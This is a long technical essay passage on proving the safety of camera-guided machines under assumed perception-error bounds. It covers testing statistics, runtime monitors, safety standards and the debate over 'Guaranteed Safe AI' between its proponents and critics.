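Only a proof can support the word "never", and only for the cases its model covers. A single bad image refutes the claim, but no number of good ones confirms it. The bounds in earlier sections divide the work between proof and testing in different ways:

| Source of the bound | What a proof establishes | What it leaves open |
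|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | The controller is safe for every permitted estimate | Whether the network's estimates stay within the contract |
| Slope limit and dense data | The error between training states, given the slope limit | The slope limit, which samples can refute but not confirm |
| Camera model | The error on every image the model can produce | Whether real images lead to the same estimates as modelled ones |
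| Conformal radius | The probability of coverage, given exchangeable cases | Whether operation resembles calibration |
| Middle reading of several sensors | The error, given a limit on compromised sensors | How many sensors an attacker controls |

Investigators can detect a violation of any of these bounds after an accident if the machine kept a log and they can reconstruct the true state. Miao and colleagues did this in simulation, tracing their remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the learned set. Such an analysis helps only later machines, and it misses violations that did no harm, because nobody investigates a run that ended safely.

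### What the developers of contracts claim

Astorga and colleagues rule out a formal proof that the network meets its contract, because nothing specifies which images belong to which true state. Besides monitored test drives, they propose extensive testing with images from the field and synthetic images of borderline and rare events. The contract lets testers search for images on which the network violates it. Astorga and colleagues add that a contract that fits all the training data does not show that the system is safe, because the data sample only some states.

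Hsieh and colleagues consider a formal link between their contract and the real network to be well beyond available techniques. They report only a measured precision, and warn that it is not a probability of system safety. In a 2026 paper, Miao and colleagues still validate conformance empirically from recorded inputs and outputs. Mitra and colleagues explain in their survey that tools for verifying neural networks do not help because they relate a network's output to its input, while a contract relates the output to the true state, which is not part of the input.

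Sayan Mitra co-wrote all four of these papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But Geng and colleagues, who work at other universities, also call a direct proof through neural perception infeasible and use statistical methods to get the error bound.

Any statistical bound depends on the conditions of the test. Peper and colleagues point out that earlier contract methods offer no guarantee when the images change from those for which engineers built the model. Their own method adds a check for new environments:

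1. From recorded runs with known true states, engineers estimate how often the network returns each range of estimates for each range of true states. They keep an interval for each probability instead of a single number.
2. A model checker computes the highest probability of failure, β, that any values within the intervals allow.
3. Engineers record labelled runs in the new environment and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that its error frequencies lie within the old intervals.

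The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the machine is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If the wall robot moved to the foggy harbour, γ would rise, which would alert the engineers before they relied on the old proof. In two simulated case studies, the check reliably distinguished familiar environments from shifted ones. It still needs true states from the new environment, so it repeats the estimation by testing and does not replace it.

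### The arithmetic of clean trials

Suppose each trial violates the bound with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent when p is greater than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a violation, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

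If 300 trials produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 1 per cent. Hsieh and colleagues get a much looser margin, 6.2 per cent, from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of violations. For a cell with no violations, the exact calculation at their 90 per cent confidence gives 0.8 per cent. But a camera that takes 15 images a second produces 54,000 an hour, so a 1 per cent rate means 540 violations an hour.

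Testing more images lowers the limit on the violation rate only slowly. A million images with no violation, or about 18.5 hours of video, limit the rate to at most one violation in roughly six hours. Even this assumes that the images are independent, but 300 consecutive frames cover 20 seconds of one scene and are closer to one trial than to 300.

Safety targets for aircraft are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for civil transport aircraft. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 machines running day and night would need about 34 years to accumulate those hours.

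Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made the same point about flight software. They calculated that if a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, a test of 10,000 copies would run for 114 years before the first failure. A system that fails a thousand times as often would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through a ten-million-hour test without a failure.

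Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is one half. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims a median of a million hours to failure must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

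Other evidence can justify only a slightly stronger starting belief. If a development method has produced nine successful products and no failures, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the tenth succeeds is 10/11. Repairs also weaken the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs its own long run without failure. Retraining a perception network is such a repair. The proof about the controller still holds, but the earlier failure-free hours came from a different network.

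### From violations to unsafe missions

The safety theorem connects these rates to accidents. Let F be the event that the perception error leaves its bound at some step of a mission, and let D be the event that the machine moves in a way its physical model doesn't allow. If neither happens, the induction shows that the machine stays safe. Every unsafe mission therefore includes F or D, and

P(unsafe mission) ≤ P(F) + P(D).

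If the physical model is right, the risk is at most the probability that the bound fails at any point in the mission. By the union bound, P(F) ≤ np if each of n steps violates the bound with probability at most p. For one-hour missions at 15 images a second and a target of one in a billion, p would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Showing this would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ images without a violation, which is again three billion hours of video.

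Butler and Finelli use the exact formula for independent failures, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, a ten-second run of 150 images has a 78 per cent chance of containing a violation. Real errors come in clusters, which makes P(F) smaller than either formula suggests. If the 540 violations an hour arrive in bursts of 150 images, there are 3.6 bursts an hour on average, so most one-hour missions would still contain at least one.

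The inequality gives only an upper bound on the risk. Most violations may be harmless, as when the wall robot misjudges the distance by a metre while it is still 10 m away, so the true risk can be far below P(F). To justify a lower figure, engineers would have to estimate how often a violation leads to harm, and the proof contains no information about that. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool called PACTI that instead starts from a minimum probability of meeting the system's requirement and computes a perception contract that tolerates occasional errors but still achieves that probability.

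The proof doesn't reduce the number of test hours, because the bound must now meet the target that the whole machine had to meet before. It does make problems show up sooner. An overestimate of 0.5 m violates the wall robot's bound at any distance, but it can cause a collision only near the wall. However, testers must know the true distance to notice the error, whereas anyone can see a collision.

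### Checks while the machine is running

A vehicle on the road has no access to its true state, so it can't directly check whether its estimates satisfy a contract. Run-time monitors instead check for indirect signs that perception has gone wrong.

Adding a second sensor comes closest to checking the bound itself. Suppose the wall robot also has a laser accurate to 0.1 m, and an alarm sounds when the camera reads more than 0.3 m farther than the laser. While the alarm is silent, the camera overestimates the distance by at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 m. The alarm therefore makes the camera's bound observable, provided that the laser's bound holds.

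This comparison misses errors with a shared cause. If the robot drives towards a glass wall, the laser and the camera may both measure the distance to the room behind it. Both distances are then several metres too long, and the alarm does not go off. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

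Butler and Finelli show how much a system's failure probability depends on whether its programs fail independently. For example, a system might run three programs once a second and decide by majority vote, with each program failing once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as 1 per cent. Experiments can't determine which figure is right, because the joint failures that testers would have to rule out are as rare as the target failure rate.

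*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the comparison to automated vehicles. One of its monitors detected inconsistencies between perception models, and another detected scenes unlike the training data. The evaluation was qualitative, covered each monitor separately, and did not test the automatic switch to a fallback controller.

Checking the readings for consistency over time needs no extra sensor. It catches sudden changes, such as a vehicle that vanishes from one image to the next. But if the wall robot's network always reads 1 m too far, its estimate still falls at exactly the robot's speed, so the readings are consistent and the check misses the error. It can also miss an error that an attacker increases slowly ("Attacks that push the error past the bound").

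A third group of monitors judges whether the network is likely to work in the current situation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides these monitors into three types. Operating-domain monitors check stated conditions such as weather or position, but miss failures that occur when those conditions are met, such as an error on a clear day. Out-of-distribution monitors flag inputs unlike the training data, which is only a rough guide to errors because a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and misread a familiar one. Out-of-model-scope monitors try to predict the network's errors from its internal activity or outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also treats out-of-distribution detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensor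 data and the model's inferences.

Networks can also be confidently wrong. A detector that misses a pedestrian may not produce even a low-confidence detection that could signal the error. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) argues that monitors that rely only on the detector's own signals can miss failures in which those signals look normal, so it adds information from a separate, general-purpose model.

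Measured detection rates vary widely. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor for a laser-based object detector on 6,019 recorded frames of city driving. The monitor uses statistics of the detector's internal activity over four frames. In 918 of the 6,019 frames, the detector had missed at least one road user, or placed one more than 3 m from its true position, in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car.

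| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms on frames without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95 per cent setting, the alarm would sound on almost four frames in five, and fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. Using the detector's confidence as the warning signal did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. They present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

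*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better results for FAME, a monitor that checks for violations of written specifications. In 100 difficult scenarios it caught 29 of 31 silent failures, or 93.5 per cent. Because the sample is so small, the true detection rate could be as low as 79 per cent. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification, but such a gap leaves a vehicle as unprotected as a faulty monitor would.

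FAME raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, and the paper reports with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 3.6 per cent. The 3/n rule gives 3 per cent. The paper's figure is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval. The two monitors' results are not directly comparable, since one comes from designed scenarios and the other from individual frames of recorded traffic.

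A monitor changes the mission-risk inequality by splitting P(F) into two terms:

P(unsafe mission) ≤ P(violation without a timely alarm) + P(alarm, but the fallback fails) + P(D).

If the bound fails in one mission in 1,000 and the monitor catches the failure in time in 95 per cent of those missions, the first term is one in 20,000. This is 20 times lower than without the monitor, but still 50,000 times higher than a target of one in a billion missions. If the fallback is itself risky, as hard braking in traffic is, every false alarm adds to the second term.

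### How safety standards treat the assumption

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. For functions that run continuously, the standard's lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which 100 robots could collect in about four months. The strictest level requires fewer than one in 100 million hours, and the same robots would need more than 300 years to show it.

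ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when no component has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to shrink the hazardous groups until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can test a known scenario, such as fog at night, and measure how often the error bound fails there. For unknown scenarios, they mostly have to rely on driving many hours in varied conditions, so the failure rate they can rule out again depends on how many trials they complete without a failure.

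The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ties its guidance on machine learning to the operating domain. Dario and colleagues quote its definition, which covers the environmental, geographical and time-of-day conditions in which a learned component is designed to work. They report that safety authorities recommend collecting training data that represent this domain, and that EASA also stresses the need to monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

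Engineers must name the set of conditions W over which an error bound is supposed to hold, and the machine must detect when it leaves W. Mitra and colleagues describe how to build a monitor that does this when the machine can't measure every relevant condition. Engineers write W as a program in Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes, and an algorithm learns to predict from the measurable variables alone whether the machine is still inside W.

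Dario and colleagues see a difficulty in defining the operating domain. Engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. A monitor can check a rule such as "no fog", but a rule about whether lane markings are too worn for the network would have to describe images. One project they cite refined the operating domain of a camera-based landing system into requirements on the images, such as geometric limits on how the runway appears. It then checked whether a public set of runway images represented that domain.

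## Does the method close the perception gap or move it?

A proof that assumes an error bound still depends on that bound, however carefully engineers test and monitor it. The same issue arises in a wider dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that advanced AI systems come with a mathematical model of the world they act on, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against that statement, relative to the model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

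Applied to a machine that steers by camera, the charge has four steps:

1. The safety theorem applies only if the perception error stays within its bound in every state the machine reaches.
2. That condition concerns real scenes and real cameras, and nobody has a complete formal model of these.
3. If something has no formal model, engineers can sample its behaviour or make assumptions about it, but they can't prove anything about it.
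4. The claim that the machine is safe is therefore no firmer than the assumed bound.

Defenders of the method have a reply to each step.

### Does every estimate have to stay within the bound?

A machine can be safe even when its errors exceed the bound. The simulated car, for example, stopped for a sign that its detector mostly missed. One reason to expect this, according to Hsieh and colleagues, is that a whole vehicle moves through scenes that change smoothly and may cope with an occasional misclassification, whereas tools that verify a network on its own must allow for the most harmful pixel pattern near an image.

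However, the proof contributes nothing to this kind of safety. A contract can also be exactly as strict as safety requires. The wall robot's contract is, so a single estimate outside it takes the robot past its 2 m limit.

Engineers can instead prove safety under a weaker condition. Suppose the wall robot's estimate is exact except in at most three images per run, and its top speed is 4 m/s. Each bad image brings it at most 0.4 m too close, so a robot that aims to stop at 3.2 m never gets closer than 2 m. This proof holds for errors of any size, but it still assumes that real runs never contain more than three bad images.

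### Can an incomplete model still be true?

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety guarantee mainly needs a sound model, in which every statement is true, rather than a complete one, from which every truth follows. Her example is a model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. An error bound has the same form, so "the overestimate is at most 0.4 m" can be true even if nobody knows how glare or worn paint causes errors.

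Engineers can only be certain of a bound so wide that it is useless, such as one that permits every estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. The highest level uses no model and requires safety in every possible world, and they suggest that engineers may want this level for sensors. Taken literally, that level would never let the wall robot approach the wall based on a camera estimate. Any useful bound rules out some estimates, which is a claim about every image the camera will record. A camera model raises the same question about the images it leaves out ("Proving a bound with a model of the camera").

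A commenter on Ammann's post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. That goes too far for places that engineers control. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, replies in the same thread that every engineering discipline simplifies the world until its problems are solvable, and cites the design rules that make computer chips behave predictably. A warehouse operator can do something similar by using fixed lighting, painting the floor and keeping people out, which limits what the camera can see, but nobody can do this for a public road.

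### Is an error bound like a sensor's datasheet?

Engineers can't prove how a brake will perform either, so they measure it and assume a minimum deceleration in their proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

Defenders of the method compare a bound on perception error to a line in a sensor's datasheet. Hsieh and colleagues describe their contract as low-dimensional, intelligible and tractable, and they derive the permitted error from the safety requirement. For lane keeping, the contract relates the car's true offset and angle to the estimated ones. Engineers can plot it, describe it in a few sentences, and test it with any image for which they know the car's position. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they would need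 user studies to claim firmly that the contract is intelligible.

The analogy depends on why people trust datasheets. A laser rangefinder times a light pulse's round trip, so a timing error of one nanosecond causes a distance error of 15 cm. Engineers know what disturbs the timing, such as temperature or a weak reflection, so they can test the sensor at the extremes and infer how it behaves in between. They also know when the method fails altogether, such as when the pulse passes through glass.

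The same is true of the imprecise speedometer in the Nautilus article. A speedometer counts wheel turns, so if a tyre with a radius of 32 cm loses 8 mm of tread, it turns faster and the reading is 2.6 per cent too high, or about 1.5 mph at 60 mph. The 5 mph margin is credible because engineers can calculate the effect of each cause of error. Drivers can also learn that a locked wheel makes the speedometer read zero.

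No comparable formula predicts a perception network's error. The aircraft-landing study found the harmful combinations of sun angle and ambient light only by searching, and the search covered just those two variables. A datasheet for the network would need an entry for every condition that affects its error, and nobody has a complete list of those conditions. Without one, separate tests in rain and in low sun don't support a firm conclusion about how the network performs when both occur together.

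In other respects the comparison favours the network. Copies of a network are identical, whereas two lasers from one factory differ slightly. A network's weights don't wear out, although the camera's lens can get scratched. Datasheet figures can also be statistical. For example, a satellite receiver's stated accuracy may cover only a share of its readings under open sky. Reflections from tall buildings can cause much larger errors, though the user can see the buildings and know to distrust the receiver.

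Engineers could test how close a network comes to having a datasheet by fixing the conditions it would list, such as distance, light and sun angle, and varying everything else, including road surface, shadows, dirt and the colours of other vehicles. If the error hardly changed, the list would probably contain the conditions that matter most. If large errors appeared, the list would be missing a condition. Hsieh and colleagues' contracts fitted better when all the test images came from a two-lane road, so the list would need to include the number of lanes.

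### What does the proof add to the assumption?

Some runs are safe even though the assumed bound on perception error fails, so the probability of safety can be higher than the probability that the bound holds. But the proof gives no reason to think it is higher.

The defenders' better reply is that the bound is easier to check than safety itself. Whether the error is within the bound depends only on one image and one true distance, while whether the wall robot ever gets too close depends on whole runs, with all their speeds and starting points. A labelled image taken 5 m from the wall tests the bound for every speed at which the robot might pass that point, as long as speed doesn't blur the image, whereas a test drive covers only one speed.

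The critics can answer that a low-dimensional bound can still cover a high-dimensional set of cases. The lane-keeping contract relates four numbers, but whether LaneNet meets it depends on every possible image of a road. The proof shows that the controller is safe if the contract holds, but not that LaneNet meets the contract on all those images.

The method closes the gap between the estimate and the machine's behaviour. It leaves open the perception gap between the image and the true state, but expresses it as an explicit bound that people can test. This is valuable in places where the bound can be tested thoroughly, such as a warehouse. On an open road, where nobody can list all the conditions that matter, the proof does much less to support the safety claim.

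### The fallen ladder

The argument so far has been about errors in variables that engineers chose to estimate. Sayan Mitra calls these errors the "known unknowns" in the Nautilus article. A second objection is about things the system has no variable for.

Astorga and colleagues first choose a set of percept variables. Their examples for a car are its own position, the road layout, and the positions and speeds of nearby pedestrians and vehicles. They define safety using only these variables and the controller's internal state. They can therefore apply the same requirement to a simple model and to the real world, but the definition doesn't cover anything without a variable.

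Suppose a car follows a van at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 m behind it. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the car reacts within 0.1 seconds. If the van brakes as hard as it can, the car travels 2.5 m further than the van before both stop, so the 40 m gap is ample. The state consists of the gap and the two speeds. Perception measures the gap to within 0.3 m, and the contract allows for an error of that size.

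The van then drives over a ladder lying lengthwise in the lane, its wheels passing on either side. The car's network detects vehicles but has no output for ladders. Its estimate of the gap to the van stays correct, and the car hits the ladder 1.6 seconds later at full speed.

The perception error was within its bound in every image, and the gap never came close to 2.5 m. The theorem's conclusions all held until the crash. The first assumption to fail was the model of the car's motion, which does not include collisions with ladders, and it failed only at the impact.

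Even if the car had detected the ladder, it would have hit it at 5 m/s had it kept to its lane, because at 25 m/s it needs 2.5 m to react and 39.1 m to brake, or 41.6 m in total. A distance that is safe behind a braking van can be unsafe if the van hides something stationary. Adding the ladder to the state therefore changes the invariant set as well as the demands on perception.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers can define safety for a whole car even when they can't define correct object detection. But a proof needs a formula, so a requirement like "never hit anything" has to replace "anything" with a list of variables or a quantity that every object affects. Their definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the safety requirement. A model without the ladder doesn't meet this definition if the safety requirement is to avoid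 physical harm, but the definition doesn't help engineers discover that the ladder is missing.

Defenders of the method can fairly reply that every method misses what nobody thought of. Hatfield-Dodds would rather engineers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong, but this also produces a list that can be incomplete. Test drives reveal the omission only if something is lying in the road. Still, a proof adds a risk of misunderstanding, because "safe" in a theorem covers only the listed variables, and a passenger will take it to mean that the car won't crash.

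Some developers treat obstacles as a separate problem. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's AI chief technologist, told Nautilus that landing involves two main tasks, aligning the aircraft with the runway and making sure the runway is clear, and that the work with Mitra seeks guarantees for both. The landing studies in earlier sections cover only alignment.

### Can a missed object count as a bounded error?

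One remedy is to replace the list of objects in the state with a quantity that any object would change. An example is the free distance, the length of clear road ahead up to a maximum of 100 m. If a ladder lies 60 m ahead and the network misses it, the estimate is 100 m and the error is 40 m. The missed object now produces an error in metres, which a contract can limit.

That contract lets the network miss a distant object for a short time. At 25 m/s the car needs 41.6 m to stop, so with 60 m of clear road it has 18.4 m to spare, which it covers in 0.74 seconds. At ten images a second, the network can miss the ladder in seven consecutive images and the car can still stop in time. The bound tightens as the car gets closer, and at 41.6 m the network can't miss the ladder even once.

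Conformal methods can include such misses in their failure probability. In the method of Dixit and colleagues, for example, an undetected chair gives a room a large score. But someone has to label the objects in the calibration rooms, and if they label only chairs, an undetected ladder doesn't affect the score. The method still depends on a list of objects, which is now in the labels instead of the state.

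Another remedy is to bound the region of clear road. The network marks the part of the road it classifies as clear, and the controller shrinks this region from its edges by a safety margin. If the network misplaces the side of a parked car by 0.3 m, a margin of at least 0.3 m is enough. The margin doesn't help if the network misses an object in the middle of the region. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a ladder along the centre line is 1.75 m from either edge, so a margin large enough to reach it would remove the whole lane.

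A third remedy is to estimate the height of the road surface at every point. Any object that is tall enough would then show up, even if no one had anticipated it. If the ladder is 8 cm high and height errors are at most 3 cm, the estimated height at the ladder is at least 5 cm, compared with at most 3 cm on a clear road.

This makes the bound much harder to read and to meet. A map of one lane for 50 m ahead, in 10 cm squares, has 17,500 heights, compared with four numbers in the lane-keeping contract. Resolution is also a problem, because 8 cm at a distance of 50 m is less than one pixel in an image 512 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees. A height map also doesn't represent ice, an overhanging cable or a child about to step off the pavement. Each needs its own variable, so a shorter list remains.

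Engineers can also exclude the ladder by restricting the operating domain to roads without debris. In Dalrymple and colleagues' outline of a self-driving car, run-time monitors check whether such assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. The backup has a smaller safety requirement and needs weaker assumptions about the surroundings. But a monitor that checks for debris must detect the ladder, so engineers would need evidence about how often it misses such objects.

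### The debate about guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is meant for AI systems far more capable than a lane-keeping controller, but much of the debate about it concerns the same gap between model and world. They come closest to the perception problem in a footnote, where they acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions that engineers have to infer from data. For a car, these conditions include where everything is now, which the perception system estimates.

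Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that obtaining data on initial conditions is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system. Ammann replies that a model doesn't need exact initial conditions if it allows for a range of them. Conformal sets and perception contracts take this approach by replacing the true state with a set of possible states. It remains an open question whether that set contains the true state.

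Dickson mainly argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He uses self-driving cars as his reference case because they rely heavily on machine learning, put lives at risk and have attracted large investments, yet no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash. He also cites NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in the analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the total risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent.

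Dickson still expects verification to make cars and drones safer by proving properties of their approximate models of the world. He could accept a perception contract as a conditional statement and object only to calling it a guarantee about the car.

Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson misdescribes the proposal. The safety requirement may contain probabilities of harm, so nobody has to promise a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same arithmetic turns a violation rate per image into a risk for a whole mission. For perception, ε again has to come from testing (see "Can the assumed bound be checked?").

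Ammann relies partly on run-time monitoring to catch errors in the model. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The developers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This approximation has no certified error bound, but she suggests that a monitor could detect when real data depart from it and switch to a backup controller. Monitoring works less well for perception, because a constant error in the robot's distance readings would not make the ball appear to depart from its predicted path the way a wrong model of the bounce does.

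In the comment that is evidently his, Hatfield-Dodds praises monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if the guarantee were real. This objection doesn't apply to perception contracts, because their guarantee is conditional and a monitor can watch for signs that the condition doesn't hold. He also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that proofs are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that proofs are necessary.

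Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann quotes, holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world because this would require a perfect measure of what the system doesn't know. Ammann proposes proving less. In one design she describes, an unverified controller may act as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring the machine back to safety, and engineers need to check this only a couple of steps ahead. For the wall robot, the camera network could set the speed while a laser triggers the brakes, so the proof would rely on the laser's physics instead of a bound on the network's error. This moves the gap to a better place but doesn't close it, because a laser mounted at bumper height would pass over the ladder without detecting it.

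Ammann considers the approach best suited to domains with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She also lists self-driving cars among its current or near-future applications, but by her criterion the approach suits a car's tyres and brakes much better than its camera images or the pedestrians around it.

Omohundro argues that safety proofs are necessary even if they are difficult, because powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness in a complex system without one. For perception, this argument concerns deliberate attacks, and a proof against them is only as good as its description of what the attacker can do (see "Attacks that push the error past the bound").

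Safeguarded AI, the main public programme behind these ideas, has since changed direction. Dalrymple launched it at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), he described a move away from "narrowly targeting assurance for cyber-physical system control" to a wider set of mathematical tools that also covers software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes tools that would let many AI agents produce formally verified products quickly. The programme now applies its tools to cybersecurity, where a verifier can read a program's exact text instead of inferring it from images. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to rapid advances in AI, not to the critics' objections about physical systems.

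### What evidence would change these views

Hatfield-Dodds, if the comment is his, says he would love to see a demonstration project, and mentions a bet he might lose. Dickson's scepticism rests partly on the lack of any physical system with a formal guarantee about its behaviour in the world, so a working example would weaken his case. Ammann sees it as a key question whether AI tools will help people build good models faster and for more complex environments, so evidence that they don't would count against her position.

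For perception, the most useful evidence would be a public record of how a bound fails. Before deployment, developers would publish the error bound, the operating domain and the list of variables. An independent group would then fit some of the vehicles with reference sensors, log every violation and identify its cause. If nearly all violations came from causes on the published list, such as fog or low sun, the bound would be working like a datasheet, but if new causes kept appearing, the critics' objection would still hold.

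The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, gives the probability that the next violation will have a cause nobody has seen before. It is roughly the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the total number of violations. If 200 violations include 30 with a cause that occurred only once, the estimate is 15 per cent. The record would also have to include every object that a vehicle hits or narrowly misses, including those the system has no variable for. Otherwise, the ladder would be missing from this count too.
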